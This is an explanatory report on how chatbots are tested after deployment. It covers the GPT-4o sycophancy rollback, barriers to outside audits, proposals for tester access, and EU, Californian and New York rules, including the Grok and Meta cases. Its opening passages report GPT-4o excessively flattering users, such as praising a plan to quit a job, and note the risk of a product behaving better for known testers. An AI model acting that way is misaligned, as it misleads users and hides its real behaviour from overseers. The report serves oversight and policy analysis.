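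OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If ChatGPT tells a man that his plan to quit his job is brilliant, he may give the reply a thumbs-up immediately, but he might rate it differently if testers asked him a month later.

A much less realistic test could have done better, such as running the test of paired quarrels on the old and new versions. Nobody has shown that this would have caught the April update, and the audits found that API tests often misjudge how sycophantic a chat product is. But OpenAI only needed to know whether the new version was worse than the old one, and it could have tested both with ChatGPT's own system prompt.

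OpenAI now says that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. This is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI does not report how often this happens. A developer that delayed every launch over such doubts might gain little, and would do better to treat them as a reason to run another test. If several testers say that a model feels off, the developer can work out what they have noticed and measure it in both groups of the A/B test.

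OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, as Snapchat's paying subscribers did when they got My AI first, so their approval could mislead the company again.

The quick withdrawal shows that watching a product after launch can help developers respond to a problem quickly. But excessive flattery is unusually easy to notice, and users complained about it within days. A week-long staged launch would probably miss emotional dependence that takes months to develop.

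### What outside testers can't see or control

OpenAI could compare two versions of GPT-4o because it knew which users had which. Outside testers usually don't know this. Wang and colleagues kept their network and subscription plans constant but could not rule out that some of their accounts were in an A/B test. A company may also adjust replies using signals from the browser, even when the user has turned memory off.

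A product can also lack features that its developer has announced. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so Common Sense Media had to confirm that its accounts had the new version. The alerts about eating disorders started more than three weeks after the announcement, so a tester who checked for them in August would not have found them.

Limits on automation make large tests slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours, and paused for two hours whenever a site cut them off. Six of their benchmarks contain 28,659 questions, so asking each one once at that rate would have taken about 24 days. They used a selection of 858 instead, which would take about 17 hours. A sample of that size is enough to estimate average accuracy, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one reply in 10,000.

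Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Conversation logs contain secrets that users never agreed to share with researchers. Publishing the exact rules of a filter would help people evade it, and a program that sends thousands of messages may belong to a spammer. OpenAI says it delays linking accounts because a mistake could send alerts about a teenager to the wrong adult, or to someone dangerous.

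These reasons for restricting access apply more to the general public than to approved testers. A company could give approved testers accounts with higher message limits, a fixed version of the product and a record of which model and filters handled each message. Testers would see only their own conversations and would have to keep the details of the filters confidential. The company would also have to ensure that the product didn't behave better for known testers, since the results would then not show how it behaves for other users.

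The Youth AI Safety Institute asks for access to products before and after release, along with data sets and the results of companies' internal safety assessments. Data from real use would show things that test accounts can't, such as how often teenagers in crisis receive a hotline number, but would raise more serious privacy problems.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) gives examples from social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, adds that chatbots are much harder to audit from outside than social media, because only the user and the company can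 see a conversation. He compares chatbots with food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples to check. The comparison works better for some harms than others, because it is easier to check whether an alert reaches a parent within an hour than to define how much warmth from a chatbot is safe.

### Duties on models and duties on products

Laws differ in whether they regulate the model or the product around it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any large-scale risks. These risks can come from how people use a model, so a developer can't ignore its products altogether. But the Act does not require the developer to repeat its tests on every surface. Belli objects that both the Act and California's SB 53, which covers advanced models, rely mainly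 on companies to assess themselves and choose their own methods.

New York's law on AI companions applies to the product instead. A companion must remind users that they are talking to a machine, and must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. But the law does not require the company to test whether the procedure works in the product. A company could have a sensible written procedure and a detector that misses most spoken messages.

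The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring tests in context. It requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the risks of their services every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These assessments cover the feature in its setting, including who sees its output and how that output spreads. The maker of a small companion app has no such duty, however dangerous the app is for each user.

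Grok's altered photographs of real people led to the first major test of how this duty applies to a chatbot in a feed. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing them.

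Vergnolle reports that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service. If the Commission accepted that argument, a platform could avoid assessing a chatbot by having a sister company run it.

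The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026. A case against Meta over scam advertisements shows what may come next. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the Commission's provisional findings, to which Meta can now reply. If the Commission then confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission published these findings on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the proceedings in April 2024. If the Grok case took as long to reach the same stage, X would receive provisional findings in the autumn of 2028.
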